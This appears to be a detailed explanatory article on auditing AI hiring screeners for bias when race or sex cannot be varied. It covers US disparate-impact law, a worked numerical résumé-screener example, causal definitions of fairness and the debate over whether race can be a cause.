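# Auditing AI systems for bias when protected attributes cannot be varied

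## What an audit can and cannot vary

A bias audit examines whether a decision-making system treats people differently according to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law or the audit's own terms forbid unequal treatment. Auditors examine AI systems in medicine, lending, education and employment. Hiring is a good place to start because the systems are common there and the law is old. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

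The obvious way to audit for bias is to run an experiment in which the auditor changes an applicant's protected attribute, holds everything else fixed, and sees whether the decision changes. This kind of experiment is easy for an attribute like résumé layout. An engineer who suspects that a résumé screener marks down two-column layouts can reformat a few hundred résumés at random and compare the scores in an afternoon. An auditor cannot test for bias against women this way, for three reasons that are easy to confuse.

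### Three obstacles

An auditor cannot assign race or sex to a person. In a drug trial, the drug is assigned at random, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. When people apply through a hiring system, their race and sex are already fixed, as are the schools, neighbourhoods and first jobs that may have followed from them. Some statisticians even doubt that an attribute nobody can manipulate has causal effects.

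Many deployed systems have no input for the protected attribute. For example, a screener that reads résumé text has no "sex" field for the auditor to change. Developers often leave the field out on purpose to try to prevent discrimination.

Often nobody recorded the protected attribute, so the auditor cannot count how many members of each group the system accepted. This obstacle is growing in the United States. Since 1966, larger private employers have had to report the sex and race of their workforce on the EEO-1 form. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC 2026) proposed abolishing the form and related reports, arguing that mass collection may encourage employers to discriminate and may violate the Constitution. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu 2026) reports that the commission has since voted 2–1 to end the collection.

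The EEO-1 counts employees, so it was always of little use for studying the applicants a screener rejected. Employers must separately keep records that show how their selection procedures affect each race and sex, but the EEOC plans to withdraw that requirement too, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Even complete records depend on how race was determined, and the method has changed over time. Until a change announced in late 2005, the preferred method for the EEO-1 was for employers to identify an employee's race by looking at them.

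Each family of audit methods overcomes some of these obstacles but not others. When a protected attribute is not recorded, an auditor can infer it from other data. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for instance, estimates race from surname and place of residence. The auditor can then compare groups but still cannot assign the attribute, so inference alone cannot show what causes a difference between them.

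Paired tests do not require a record of the protected attribute, because the auditor writes both inputs. The inputs differ only in a cue, which is a signal of group membership such as a name or a dialect, and the auditor compares the outputs. The test also avoids the assignment problem, because the auditor assigns a name to a page, but the result is only the effect of that name on that system. Tests on live platforms apply the same method to services whose users and inner workings the auditor does not control. These tests can also work without a field for the attribute, but the missing record is a problem again when the outcome of interest is which real users saw an advertisement or got an offer.

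An auditor who analyzes decision records compares real people who are alike in other relevant respects, so the auditor doesn't need to assign the attribute. The attribute must be on file, or the auditor must infer it, and the conclusion is only as good as the choice of respects. An auditor who inspects the model can work without a recorded attribute by searching for proxy inputs, the variables in the system that carry information about the attribute. This search requires at least a sample of people whose group the auditor knows.

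### A résumé screener in numbers

The running example is an invented résumé screener. It receives 8,000 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B, and advances some of them to a human recruiter. Half of the applicants in group A and a quarter of those in group B are in the high qualification tier, and the rest are in the low tier.

| Group | Qualification tier | Applicants | Advanced | Rate |
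|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 4,000 | 1,920 | 48% |
| A | Low | 4,000 | 480 | 12% |
| A | Both | 8,000 | 2,400 | 30% |
| B | High | 500 | 210 | 42% |
| B | Low | 1,500 | 150 | 10% |
| B | Both | 2,000 | 360 | 18% |

The screener advances 30% of group A and 18% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 0.60. This gap is a disparity, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause.

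### Potential outcomes

To determine whether group membership causes a disparity, statisticians define two potential outcomes for each applicant. Y(A) is the decision the screener would make if the applicant belonged to group A, and Y(B) is the decision it would make if the same applicant belonged to group B, with 1 for "advance" and 0 for "reject". The effect of group membership on that applicant is Y(B) − Y(A). Only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed, so the records for a member of B contain Y(B) but not Y(A).

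Random assignment would solve this for averages, though not for individuals, because a coin toss makes the people who reveal Y(A) and the people who reveal Y(B) alike on average. Without it, the gap in the records mixes two things. Writing E[Y(A) | B] for the rate at which the screener would have advanced the actual members of B had they belonged to A, the gap splits like this:

E[Y(B) | B] − E[Y(A) | A] = (E[Y(B) | B] − E[Y(A) | B]) + (E[Y(A) | B] − E[Y(A) | A])

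The bracket that starts with E[Y(B) | B] is the effect of group membership on the members of B. The other bracket is the gap that would remain if everybody belonged to A, because the two sets of people differ in other ways. For the screener, the sum is 18 − 30 = −12 points. The split depends entirely on E[Y(A) | B], which appears in no database. Group membership accounts for the whole gap if that rate is 30%, half of it if the rate is 24%, and none of it if the rate is 18%. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions determine a single value for it, and the data alone do not do so here.

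The notation also assumes that one applicant's outcome does not depend on another applicant's group. This holds if a screener scores each résumé against a fixed cut-off, but not if it always advances the top 2,760 applicants, because moving one applicant into the top 2,760 moves another out.

A deeper difficulty is that "had they belonged to A" is ambiguous. It could mean the same résumé with a different name, or a different life, with different schools and therefore a different résumé. These are different quantities, and an auditor has to say which one is at issue.

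### A small causal graph

A causal graph makes that choice explicit. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. The screener's graph needs five points: family origins, group, qualification tier, résumé wording and decision. Arrows run from group to qualification tier (for example, through schooling) and to résumé wording (names, clubs, turns of phrase). Qualification tier and résumé wording each have an arrow to the decision. Family origins have an arrow to group, because people inherit membership, and another to the decision, because families also pass on where they live and this screener scores applicants higher for living near the office. No arrow runs directly from group to decision, because the screener has no field for group.

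Qualification tier and résumé wording are mediators, variables through which the attribute affects the outcome. Family origins are a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts comparisons between groups. An auditor who wants to measure the whole effect of group membership should compare people with the same family origins to remove that distortion, but should not compare only people in the same qualification tier, because that would remove part of the effect.

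That second comparison is still right for the narrower question of whether the screener treats equally qualified people alike, but even then it can go wrong. Suppose some applicants pay for coaching, which both lifts them into the high tier and improves their wording, and nobody recorded who did. If members of B find it harder to reach the high tier, those who get there may have had coaching more often than members of A in the same tier. The two groups' rates within the tier would then differ partly because of coaching.

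An auditor cannot tell from the graph which routes are unfair. A gap that runs through schooling may be an injustice the employer is not to blame for, or one the employer should not pass on. Researchers have used such graphs to define formal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. US law drew its own distinction long before researchers proposed these criteria.

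### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids two kinds of employment discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 U.S. Supreme Court case about promotion tests for firefighters, describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. Disparate impact covers policies that are not meant to discriminate but in fact disproportionately burden minorities. The disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to FindLaw's summary, the Court held that seemingly neutral requirements can discriminate without any proof of intent, and that employers must show that such requirements relate to the job.

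An employer who tells a screener to reject women commits disparate treatment. If the screener instead rewards an unbroken work history, and so advances fewer women, the employer may face a disparate impact claim. The plaintiff must show that a particular procedure causes the disparity. To avoid liability, the employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

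US agencies use a rule of thumb to decide when a disparity is large enough to matter. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (2024) still included in its regulations, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The screener's rates of 18% and 30% give a ratio of 0.60, well below that threshold. Because the rule uses ratios, the same 12-point gap can pass when both rates are higher. For example, rates of 78% and 90% give a ratio of 0.87.

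The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. Agencies may not treat a larger difference as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. For example, if ten people applied from each group, and five advanced from A and three from B, the ratio would again be 0.60, but moving one place from A to B would make the rates equal. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" approach, agencies do not usually examine the components of a hiring process that shows no adverse impact as a whole, so a skewed screener can go unnoticed if later interviews offset it. If a group is underrepresented in the job and the employer kept no data on impact, the agencies may infer adverse impact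 from that failure.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to AI selection tools. But in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

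The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, and some states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers now find it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). For auditors, the most important part of the opinion is probably its requirement that plaintiffs show that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes. The opinion also requires plaintiffs to name an equally effective alternative with less unequal results, and a ratio of 0.60 neither establishes the cause nor identifies an alternative.

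### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its influence

Leaving race and sex out of a system's inputs, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", does not prevent discrimination by race or sex, because other inputs carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) explains that a name on a résumé can reveal gender, and so can a combination of individually harmless details, such as a browsing history. A model that learns from past decisions will use these inputs if they help to predict those decisions.

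A little arithmetic shows how much can get through. Suppose that all applicants are equally qualified, that 20% belong to group B, and that past recruiters scored members of B 10 points lower. A developer deletes the group column and fits a linear model to the old scores. One remaining input is x = s + v, where s is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, and v is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. (Ceccon and colleagues build their artificial proxies in this form.) The variance of s is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so least squares gives x a weight of

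−10 × 0.16 / (0.16 + σ²).

On average x is one unit higher for B than for A, so the size of this weight is also the average penalty that the new model imposes on B. After the developer deletes the column, 8 of the original 10 penalty points remain with σ = 0.2, 5 remain with σ = 0.4, and 1.4 remain even with σ = 1, where x is only a weak indicator of any individual's group.

Real systems have many such inputs, which predict the protected attribute better together than singly, so Ceccon and colleagues measure proxies jointly. They train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs and report its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In experiments on seven datasets, they planted biases in the training data and kept the test data clean.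 Having too few examples from the disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers commonly assume. Proxies together with label bias (recorded outcomes tilted against the group), the combination in the arithmetic above, could be far more damaging.

Deleting the proxies as well is a common remedy. In the running example, the qualification tier is itself a proxy, since half of A and only a quarter of B are in the high tier. Deleting every input that carries information about group would therefore remove the tier too, which would defeat much of the purpose of having a screener.

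## Causal definitions of fairness and what each asks an auditor to estimate

Almost every useful input to a screener carries some information about group membership, so an auditor needs a way to decide which influences of group are unfair. Causal definitions of fairness compare the decisions people received with those they would have received after a specified change. The definitions differ in what changes and what stays fixed, so they can give very different answers for the same records.

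### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known definition comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Let X be everything on an applicant's record apart from group. A screener is counterfactually fair to members of B if, for every possible record x,

P(Y(A) = 1 | X = x, group = B) = P(Y(B) = 1 | X = x, group = B).

The same must hold for members of A, with A and B swapped. Both sides of the equation concern the same people, the members of B who have record x. The left side is the probability that the screener would have advanced them if they had belonged to A, including the effect of any changes this would have made to their records.

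To compute the left side, an auditor needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each item on the record arises from group and from background variables, U, which group does not affect. Suppose that the screener advances everybody who scores at least 60 on a skills test. The score equals U for members of A and U − 10 for members of B, perhaps because of worse schooling. An applicant from B scored 55. The calculation has three steps:

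1. Infer the background variables ("abduction"). A member of B who scored 55 must have U = 65.
2. Change the attribute in the model ("action"). The applicant now belongs to A, and U stays at 65.
3. Recompute the decision ("prediction"). The score becomes 65, and the screener advances the applicant.

The decision changes, so the screener is not counterfactually fair, even though group is not one of its inputs. Often the record does not determine U exactly, so the first and last steps each give a probability distribution instead of a single value.

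A screener that added 10 points to the scores of members of B would pass, because it would in effect decide on U alone. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone overcharges people of that race. If the preference for red is αR + βU and the accident risk is γU, where R is race and U is aggressiveness, a linear model that uses both colour and race gives colour a weight of γ/β and race a weight of −αγ/β. The race terms then cancel and only γU remains.

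This cancellation depends on the causal graph, and the same regression would be unfair if race also affected the recorded outcome directly. The remedy is also legally awkward, because an employer who adds points for one group is deliberately treating applicants differently by group.

The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to use only inputs that group does not affect, even indirectly. In the running example's graph, this excludes the qualification tier and the résumé wording, and leaves only whether the applicant lives near the office, which depends on family origins. Screening applicants on where they live while ignoring their qualifications looks absurd. Kusner and colleagues would reply that the list of protected attributes is too short, because causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race, should normally be protected too. But protecting family origins too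 would leave no recorded inputs, so the screener would have to rely on inferred background variables.

They tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades. Because they believed that race and sex affected every available score, they inferred a hidden variable, "knowledge", from college grades and entrance test scores, and predicted from that. The root-mean-square error was 0.929, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out only race and sex and 0.873 for one that used all the variables. When they changed students' race in simulations, the predictions of both ordinary models shifted. The simulations assumed that the knowledge model was true, so they are not evidence for it.

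### Why an average effect is a weaker test

Experiments usually estimate an average interventional effect. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the idea with a lawn sprinkler. Looking at the days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes is different from setting it to ten minutes every day, which they write as do(ten minutes). A fairness criterion of this kind would require

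P(Y = 1 | do(group = A)) = P(Y = 1 | do(group = B)).

The average effect of group can be zero even when group changes the outcome for many individuals. Suppose that, out of 100 applicants, a screener would advance 20 only if they belonged to A and another 20 only if they belonged to B. The average effect is zero, but the outcome depends on group for 40 people. Kusner and colleagues reject average criteria for this reason.

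Comparing people with identical records can mislead in the opposite direction. Take the screener that adds 10 points for members of B, and two applicants who both scored 55. The one from B has U = 65 and advances, while the one from A has U = 55 and does not. An auditor who compares people with equal scores will find a large effect of group, although changing either applicant's group would not change the screener's decision about them.

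### Total, direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of group, including effects that run through qualifications. To find out how much runs along each route, an auditor needs finer quantities. Let M(A) be the tier an applicant would be in as a member of A. Let Y(B, M(A)) be the decision the applicant would get as a member of B who nevertheless had the tier they would have had in A. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplied the basis for these definitions:

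- The total effect is E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)].
- The natural direct effect is E[Y(B, M(A))] − E[Y(A)]. Group changes, and each applicant's tier stays as it would have been in A.
- The natural indirect effect is E[Y(B)] − E[Y(B, M(A))]. Only the tier changes.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. A path-specific effect is more general, because the auditor chooses which arrows carry the change. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give an example from college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores, and preparation also affects test scores. A college may accept the influence of preparation but object to the direct route from opportunities to test scores, which could reflect access to test coaching. To isolate that route, the auditor changes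 race, recomputes opportunities, and then recomputes the test score from the new opportunities and the applicant's actual preparation. The auditor then estimates what the college would decide given that score and the applicant's actual race.

Drawing a full causal graph is hard when a system has many inputs. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proposes a template called the Standard Fairness Model, which has only four parts: the protected attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome. The auditor sorts the variables into these parts and can ignore the arrows within each part, but has to assume that no hidden variable links one part to another. The template also lets the auditor separate out the spurious effect, which is the part of a disparity that comes from confounders rather than being caused by the attribute.

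Each quantity resembles a question that lawyers already ask.

| Quantity | What changes | Legal question it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | One person's group, and everything that follows from it | Would this person have got the same decision but for their group? |
| Total effect | The same, averaged over everybody | Does group cause any of the disparity? |
| Natural direct effect | Group, with the mediators held where they were | Disparate treatment |
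| Natural indirect effect | The mediators only | Disparate impact of a neutral requirement |
| Path-specific effect | Whatever lies on the chosen routes | Which requirements does business necessity justify? |

The link to disparate treatment has some support in the case law. Pearl quotes *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, in which a federal appeals court said the central question in employment discrimination is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same." Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find similar reasoning in the Supreme Court's "but-for" test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). They note that in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court refused to infer discrimination from a group disparity alone.

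The resemblance is loose, however. Disparate treatment depends on intent, which none of these quantities measures. A disparate impact claim starts from the whole gap, including any spurious part.

The natural indirect effect is also too coarse for the business necessity question because, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out, it combines justified and unjustified routes. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) separates them by counting as indirect discrimination only the effects that pass through "redlining" attributes, which are proxies for group membership whose use isn't justified. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies a similar split to language models that score résumés.

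The mathematics does not determine which routes are permissible. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, leave that choice to domain experts. *Mind the Gap* (2024), also by Plečko and Bareinboim, adds an intermediate category, in which a route may pass on disparities already in the predicted scores, but converting the scores into yes-or-no decisions must not increase those disparities.

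### Splitting the screener's gap

A gap by itself is compatible with any of these routes. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with two models of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 points higher than women's. In the first, the university ignores sex. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments 10%, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to science. This produces the 14-point gap because men are 20 points more likely to apply to science, where the admission rate is 70 points higher (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the second, department makes no difference and the university favours men by 14 points. An auditor can tell the two models apart only by looking at departments as well as totals.

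The screener's records include the tier, so the auditor can attempt a split. Leave family origins aside for the moment. The screener advances 30% of group A, half of whom are in the high tier. Among members of B, it advances 42% of the high tier and 10% of the low tier. With A's mix of tiers and B's rates, it would advance

0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 10% = 26%.

The 4-percentage-point drop from 30% to 26% is the natural direct effect, which does not pass through the tier. The remaining 8-point drop, from 26% to 18%, is the natural indirect effect, which operates through the tier.

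The auditor could equally have kept B's mix of tiers and used A's rates, which gives 0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 12% = 21%. Then 3 points of the gap (21% to 18%) do not run through the tier, and 9 points do. The answers differ because the screener's rates for the two groups differ by 6 points in the high tier and 2 points in the low tier. Half of A but only a quarter of B is in the high tier, so the average difference is 4 points with A's mix and 3 with B's. Both figures are correct, but 3 is more relevant if the question is what the actual members of B lose.

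Averaging can also hide a direct effect completely. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up whose hiring rate is 20 points lower for younger women than for younger men, and 20 points lower for older men than for older women. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the natural direct effect is zero. Calculating it separately for each age group reveals both biases.

Family origins determine both group membership and where applicants live, so part of the gap can be spurious. Suppose that 60% of A and 40% of B live near the office, in both tiers, and that living nearby adds 10 points to anybody's chance of advancing. Location then accounts for 2 points of the gap in each tier (10 × 0.2), and group membership does not cause those points. That leaves an effect through résumé wording of 4 points in the high tier and none in the low tier, or 2 points on average with A's mix of tiers.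 The 12-point gap therefore consists of 8 points through the tier, 2 through résumé wording and 2 that are spurious. An auditor who did not know where applicants live would have attributed all 12 to group membership.

The screener has no field for group, so the 4 points outside the tier must run through other inputs. They count as "direct" only because the auditor listed the tier as the sole mediator. If the auditor also lists wording, the natural direct effect falls to zero, though the screener has not changed. A reader who equates the direct effect with disparate treatment could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system, so an auditor who reports a direct effect should say which mediators' paths it excludes.

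### What the split assumes

The 26% is calculated directly from the records. Interpreting it as E[Y(B, M(A))], the rate at which applicants would advance if they were members of B but had the tiers they would have had as members of A, requires three assumptions.

The calculation works only if the graph is correct. For example, if the résumé's wording influences whoever assigns the tier, then wording affects both the tier and the decision, so the calculation no longer isolates the effect that passes through the tier.

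There must also be no unmeasured confounding between group, tier and decision. Coaching that applicants received but the data do not record would violate this assumption. In *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) consider the assumption strong in fairness problems, where important factors such as socioeconomic status are hard to measure. Their method tries to infer the hidden confounders from other variables, so it relies instead on an assumption about how informative those variables are.

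The third assumption, cross-world independence, is stranger. It requires that the tier an applicant would have in A tells us nothing about the decision they would get as a member of B in a given tier. Suppose that a quarter of applicants would be in the high tier whichever group they belonged to, and half would be in the low tier either way. The remaining quarter, the "movers", would be in the high tier only as members of A. Now imagine placing everybody in B and in the high tier. The screener advances 42% of those who would always be in the high tier, 34% of the movers and 46% of those who would always be in the low tier. The average is

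0.25 × 42% + 0.25 × 34% + 0.5 × 46% = 42%,

which is what the records show. Even an experiment that assigned groups and tiers at random would find 42%. But the natural direct effect depends on how the movers in particular would fare. If the low-tier rate is 10% as before, the 26% becomes

0.25 × 42% + 0.25 × 34% + 0.5 × 10% = 24%,

and the direct effect is 6 points instead of 4. No experiment can detect the difference, because nobody can have the tier they would get in one group while belonging to the other.

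Counterfactuals about individuals are even harder to estimate. Consider two models of a screener in which each applicant has a random number between 0 and 1, and members of A advance if their number is below 0.30. Members of B advance if their number is below 0.18 in the first model, or above 0.82 in the second. Both models advance 30% of A and 18% of B, and would do so even if an experimenter could assign group by coin toss. But group changes the outcome for 12% of applicants in the first model and 48% in the second. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, so the equations are generally unfalsifiable even with experiments on every variable.

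An auditor who can run the screener can directly test the last link in the chain, from record to decision, by submitting any record and observing the result. The remaining uncertainty is about which record a particular member of B would have had as a member of A.

### The selection problem

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the models researchers usually fit misrepresent those records. Almost all the models they found assume that the background variables are independent of one another and that the protected attribute shares no causes with anything else. Together, these assumptions imply that members of B, had they belonged to A, would on average have looked exactly like the actual members of A. Random assignment guarantees this in a drug trial. In the law school data, the assumptions imply that every man who applied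 would still have gone to college and taken the entrance test if he had been born female, and that these hypothetical women would have had the same spread of grades as the women who applied.

The assumption is hard to believe of any society that discourages women from studying law, and it can produce results that seem plainly unfair. Fawkes and colleagues imagine an applicant with a disability that halves the hours they can study. Someone who still manages to apply is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have outperformed most other applicants. The standard model instead matches this person with an average applicant who has no disability, so a "counterfactually fair" system gives them no credit for what they overcame.

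The underlying problem is selection. Sex may be nearly random at birth, but not among law school applicants, because both sex and grades affect who applies. The applicants a job screener evaluates are self-selected in the same way.

Data alone can sometimes rule out the standard models. The Adult dataset, a common benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census, includes only people who meet certain conditions, such as working a positive number of hours. Women were about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included, but a woman in the census who met the conditions was certain to be included. For a standard model to be right, her chance of inclusion had she been a man would have to be 1/0.48, or more than 200%, which is impossible. A dataset that passes this check may still violate the models' assumption.

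If the standard models are wrong, a system that satisfies counterfactual fairness according to one of them is guaranteed only to have equal selection rates across groups (demographic parity), which an auditor can check without a causal model. Estimates of path-specific effects also become unreliable, because the usual methods need the same independence assumption. Fawkes and colleagues limit this analysis to sex. They consider the assumption unreasonable for race even in the general population, since a child's race is correlated with family education and neighbourhood from birth.

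### Policies built to satisfy the definitions

Even if an auditor could estimate everything perfectly, it would not follow that a decision-maker should eliminate the unfair effects. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what happens when a college chooses its admissions policy to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. They considered definitions that limit the effect of race on decisions, such as counterfactual and path-specific fairness, and definitions that compare people by what would happen to them after a decision. One definition of the second kind requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted.

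They proved that, for most of these definitions and almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies the definition is strongly Pareto dominated. The college could instead choose a policy that admits no more students and that everyone in a broad group of stakeholders would prefer. In the admissions example, this group includes everyone who values graduation and either values diversity or is neutral about it. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, each causal definition they tested led to fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some alternative policy.

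Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, admitting everybody with the same probability regardless of race or test score. For the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission, counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the test scores the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. None of those chances can be higher than the maximum, so the average can equal the maximum only if all of them do. Every applicant in the other group therefore has the maximum chance. Applying the same argument from that group back to the first shows that everybody does.

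The argument assumes that a person with any given score has some chance of every other score in the counterfactual world. It fails if changing race shifts everybody's score by the same amount. This happens in the skills test described earlier, where being in B always lowers a score by exactly 10 points. A cut-off of 60 for A and 50 for B is counterfactually fair there and is nothing like a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare, which seems right, since a disadvantage in schooling surely affects some people more than others.

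These results are about designing policies, so measured effects can still be useful to an auditor. If 2 points of a gap arise through résumé wording, the employer should want to know, whatever the best response is. But the results are a reason not to treat zero effect as the automatic target. Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead have decision-makers choose policies by their expected consequences, which also requires causal estimates.

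### How defenders reply

Kusner and colleagues accept that their models rest on untestable assumptions, but reply that the alternatives do too, less openly. Someone who reports a zero average effect and concludes that the system treats individuals fairly is assuming that no large harms and benefits cancel out, which is itself a claim about counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues prefer to state the assumptions, treat the model as provisional and revise it when new data contradict it. This is a good argument for writing the graph down, but it gives no reason to think any particular graph is correct.

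Anthis and Veitch offer a more practical defence by showing that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a statistic the auditor can measure, if the auditor knows how bias entered the data. Suppose that race affects whether police detect and prosecute a crime but not whether somebody commits one. A system that predicts reoffending is then counterfactually fair exactly when it does so at equal rates across races. If the bias comes from how people entered the dataset, the auditor needs a different test, such as whether those rates are equal among people with the same true outcome. An auditor who is wrong about the source of the bias will therefore choose the wrong test.

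They also dispute that fairness must reduce accuracy. They prove that, under certain conditions, if selection created the link between group and outcome, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate of all predictors in a population without that selection. This does not contradict Nilforoshan and colleagues, because it assumes that group has no effect on the outcome, whereas in the admissions example race affects who graduates through its effect on preparation.

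When experts disagree about the graph, Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. An auditor can similarly report an estimate for each model. If nothing confounds the comparison, the screener's natural direct effect is 4 points with A's mix of tiers and 3 with B's. With A's mix, it is 2 points if the figures for location are right, and 6 if location is irrelevant but the movers fare as badly as supposed. An employer who objects to one of these estimates then has to say which assumption is wrong. For location, at least, the applicants' addresses could show whether the assumption is right.

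## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

Most estimates for the screener compare what happened to members of B with what would have happened to them had they been members of A. Some statisticians object that no such quantity exists, however good the data.

### No causation without manipulation

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the classic version of this objection. An effect compares two potential outcomes, and both must make sense for the same person. A student who was coached could have gone without coaching, but Holland argues that a student who is a woman could not have been a man and still been the same student, so there is no second outcome to compare with the first. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin summarized this view in the motto "no causation without manipulation".

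The manipulation only has to be possible in principle, so ethical and practical obstacles do not stop something from being a cause. Holland compares three explanations of why a student did well in an exam. "Her teacher coached her" names a cause. "She studied" is a doubtful case, because studying is voluntary and an experimenter cannot simply assign it. "She is a woman" does not name a cause, and can only mean that women did better than men on average.

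If Holland is right, the screener's 12-point disparity is still a fact, but it makes no sense to ask how much of it group membership causes. The rate at which members of B would have advanced had they belonged to A, E[Y(A) | B], would be meaningless rather than unknown.

*Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013) rejects two premises of this argument. The first is that every cause has a well-defined effect on individuals. Holland's rule excludes achievement at primary school, because it is hard to see how an experimenter could assign it. Yet achievement plainly affects which secondary school a child attends, so the rule misses some real causes. The second premise is that nobody could have been of a different race. Marcellesi replies that something can be possible even if no experiment could bring it about. He also describes an experiment that might change a person's race, in which scientists use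 genetic engineering to randomly assign biological traits to embryos, and assign environments by moving the embryos between mothers. This would be abhorrent, but Holland's rule sets ethics aside. Marcellesi concedes that the experiment would not work if a person's race depends on who their biological parents are.

Clark and Madelyn Glymour also defended treating race and sex as causes in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe this camp as holding that obstacles to manipulating something do not affect whether it is a cause. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), Suk and Lyu cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of the moon, which causes tides although nobody can move it.

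These replies seem to show that race can be a cause, but they do not give an auditor a useful quantity to measure. Reassigned embryos would grow up with different schools, neighbourhoods and names, so the experiment would measure the combined effect of a lifetime of such differences. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, note that this effect is clearly not what courts or social scientists mean by discrimination.

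### Varying what the decision-maker perceives

Rubin himself helped find a way round the motto. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) studies the decision-maker's perception of race instead of the applicant's actual race. An experimenter can change that perception by changing the name on a file.

This also changes when the treatment begins. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places it at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait. If the treatment is race from birth, the qualification tier is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the effect. If the treatment begins when the résumé arrives, the tier is already fixed and the auditor may hold it constant. The relevant gaps are then 6 points in the high tier and 2 in the low tier, minus any part explained by location or unrecorded coaching. The auditor should not hold later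 variables constant, such as a recruiter's interview notes, because the perception may have influenced them.

The drawback is that this approach ignores everything that happened before the résumé. The 8 points that come through the tier no longer count as an effect of race, even if unequal schooling is the greater injustice.

Marcellesi has three objections to this approach:

- It is ad hoc. If perceived race replaces race, perceived experience should replace experience.
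- It does not specify whose perception matters when there are many employers.
- An employer who judges race by skin colour may really be discriminating by skin colour, and will mistreat some people of other races while sparing some members of the target group.

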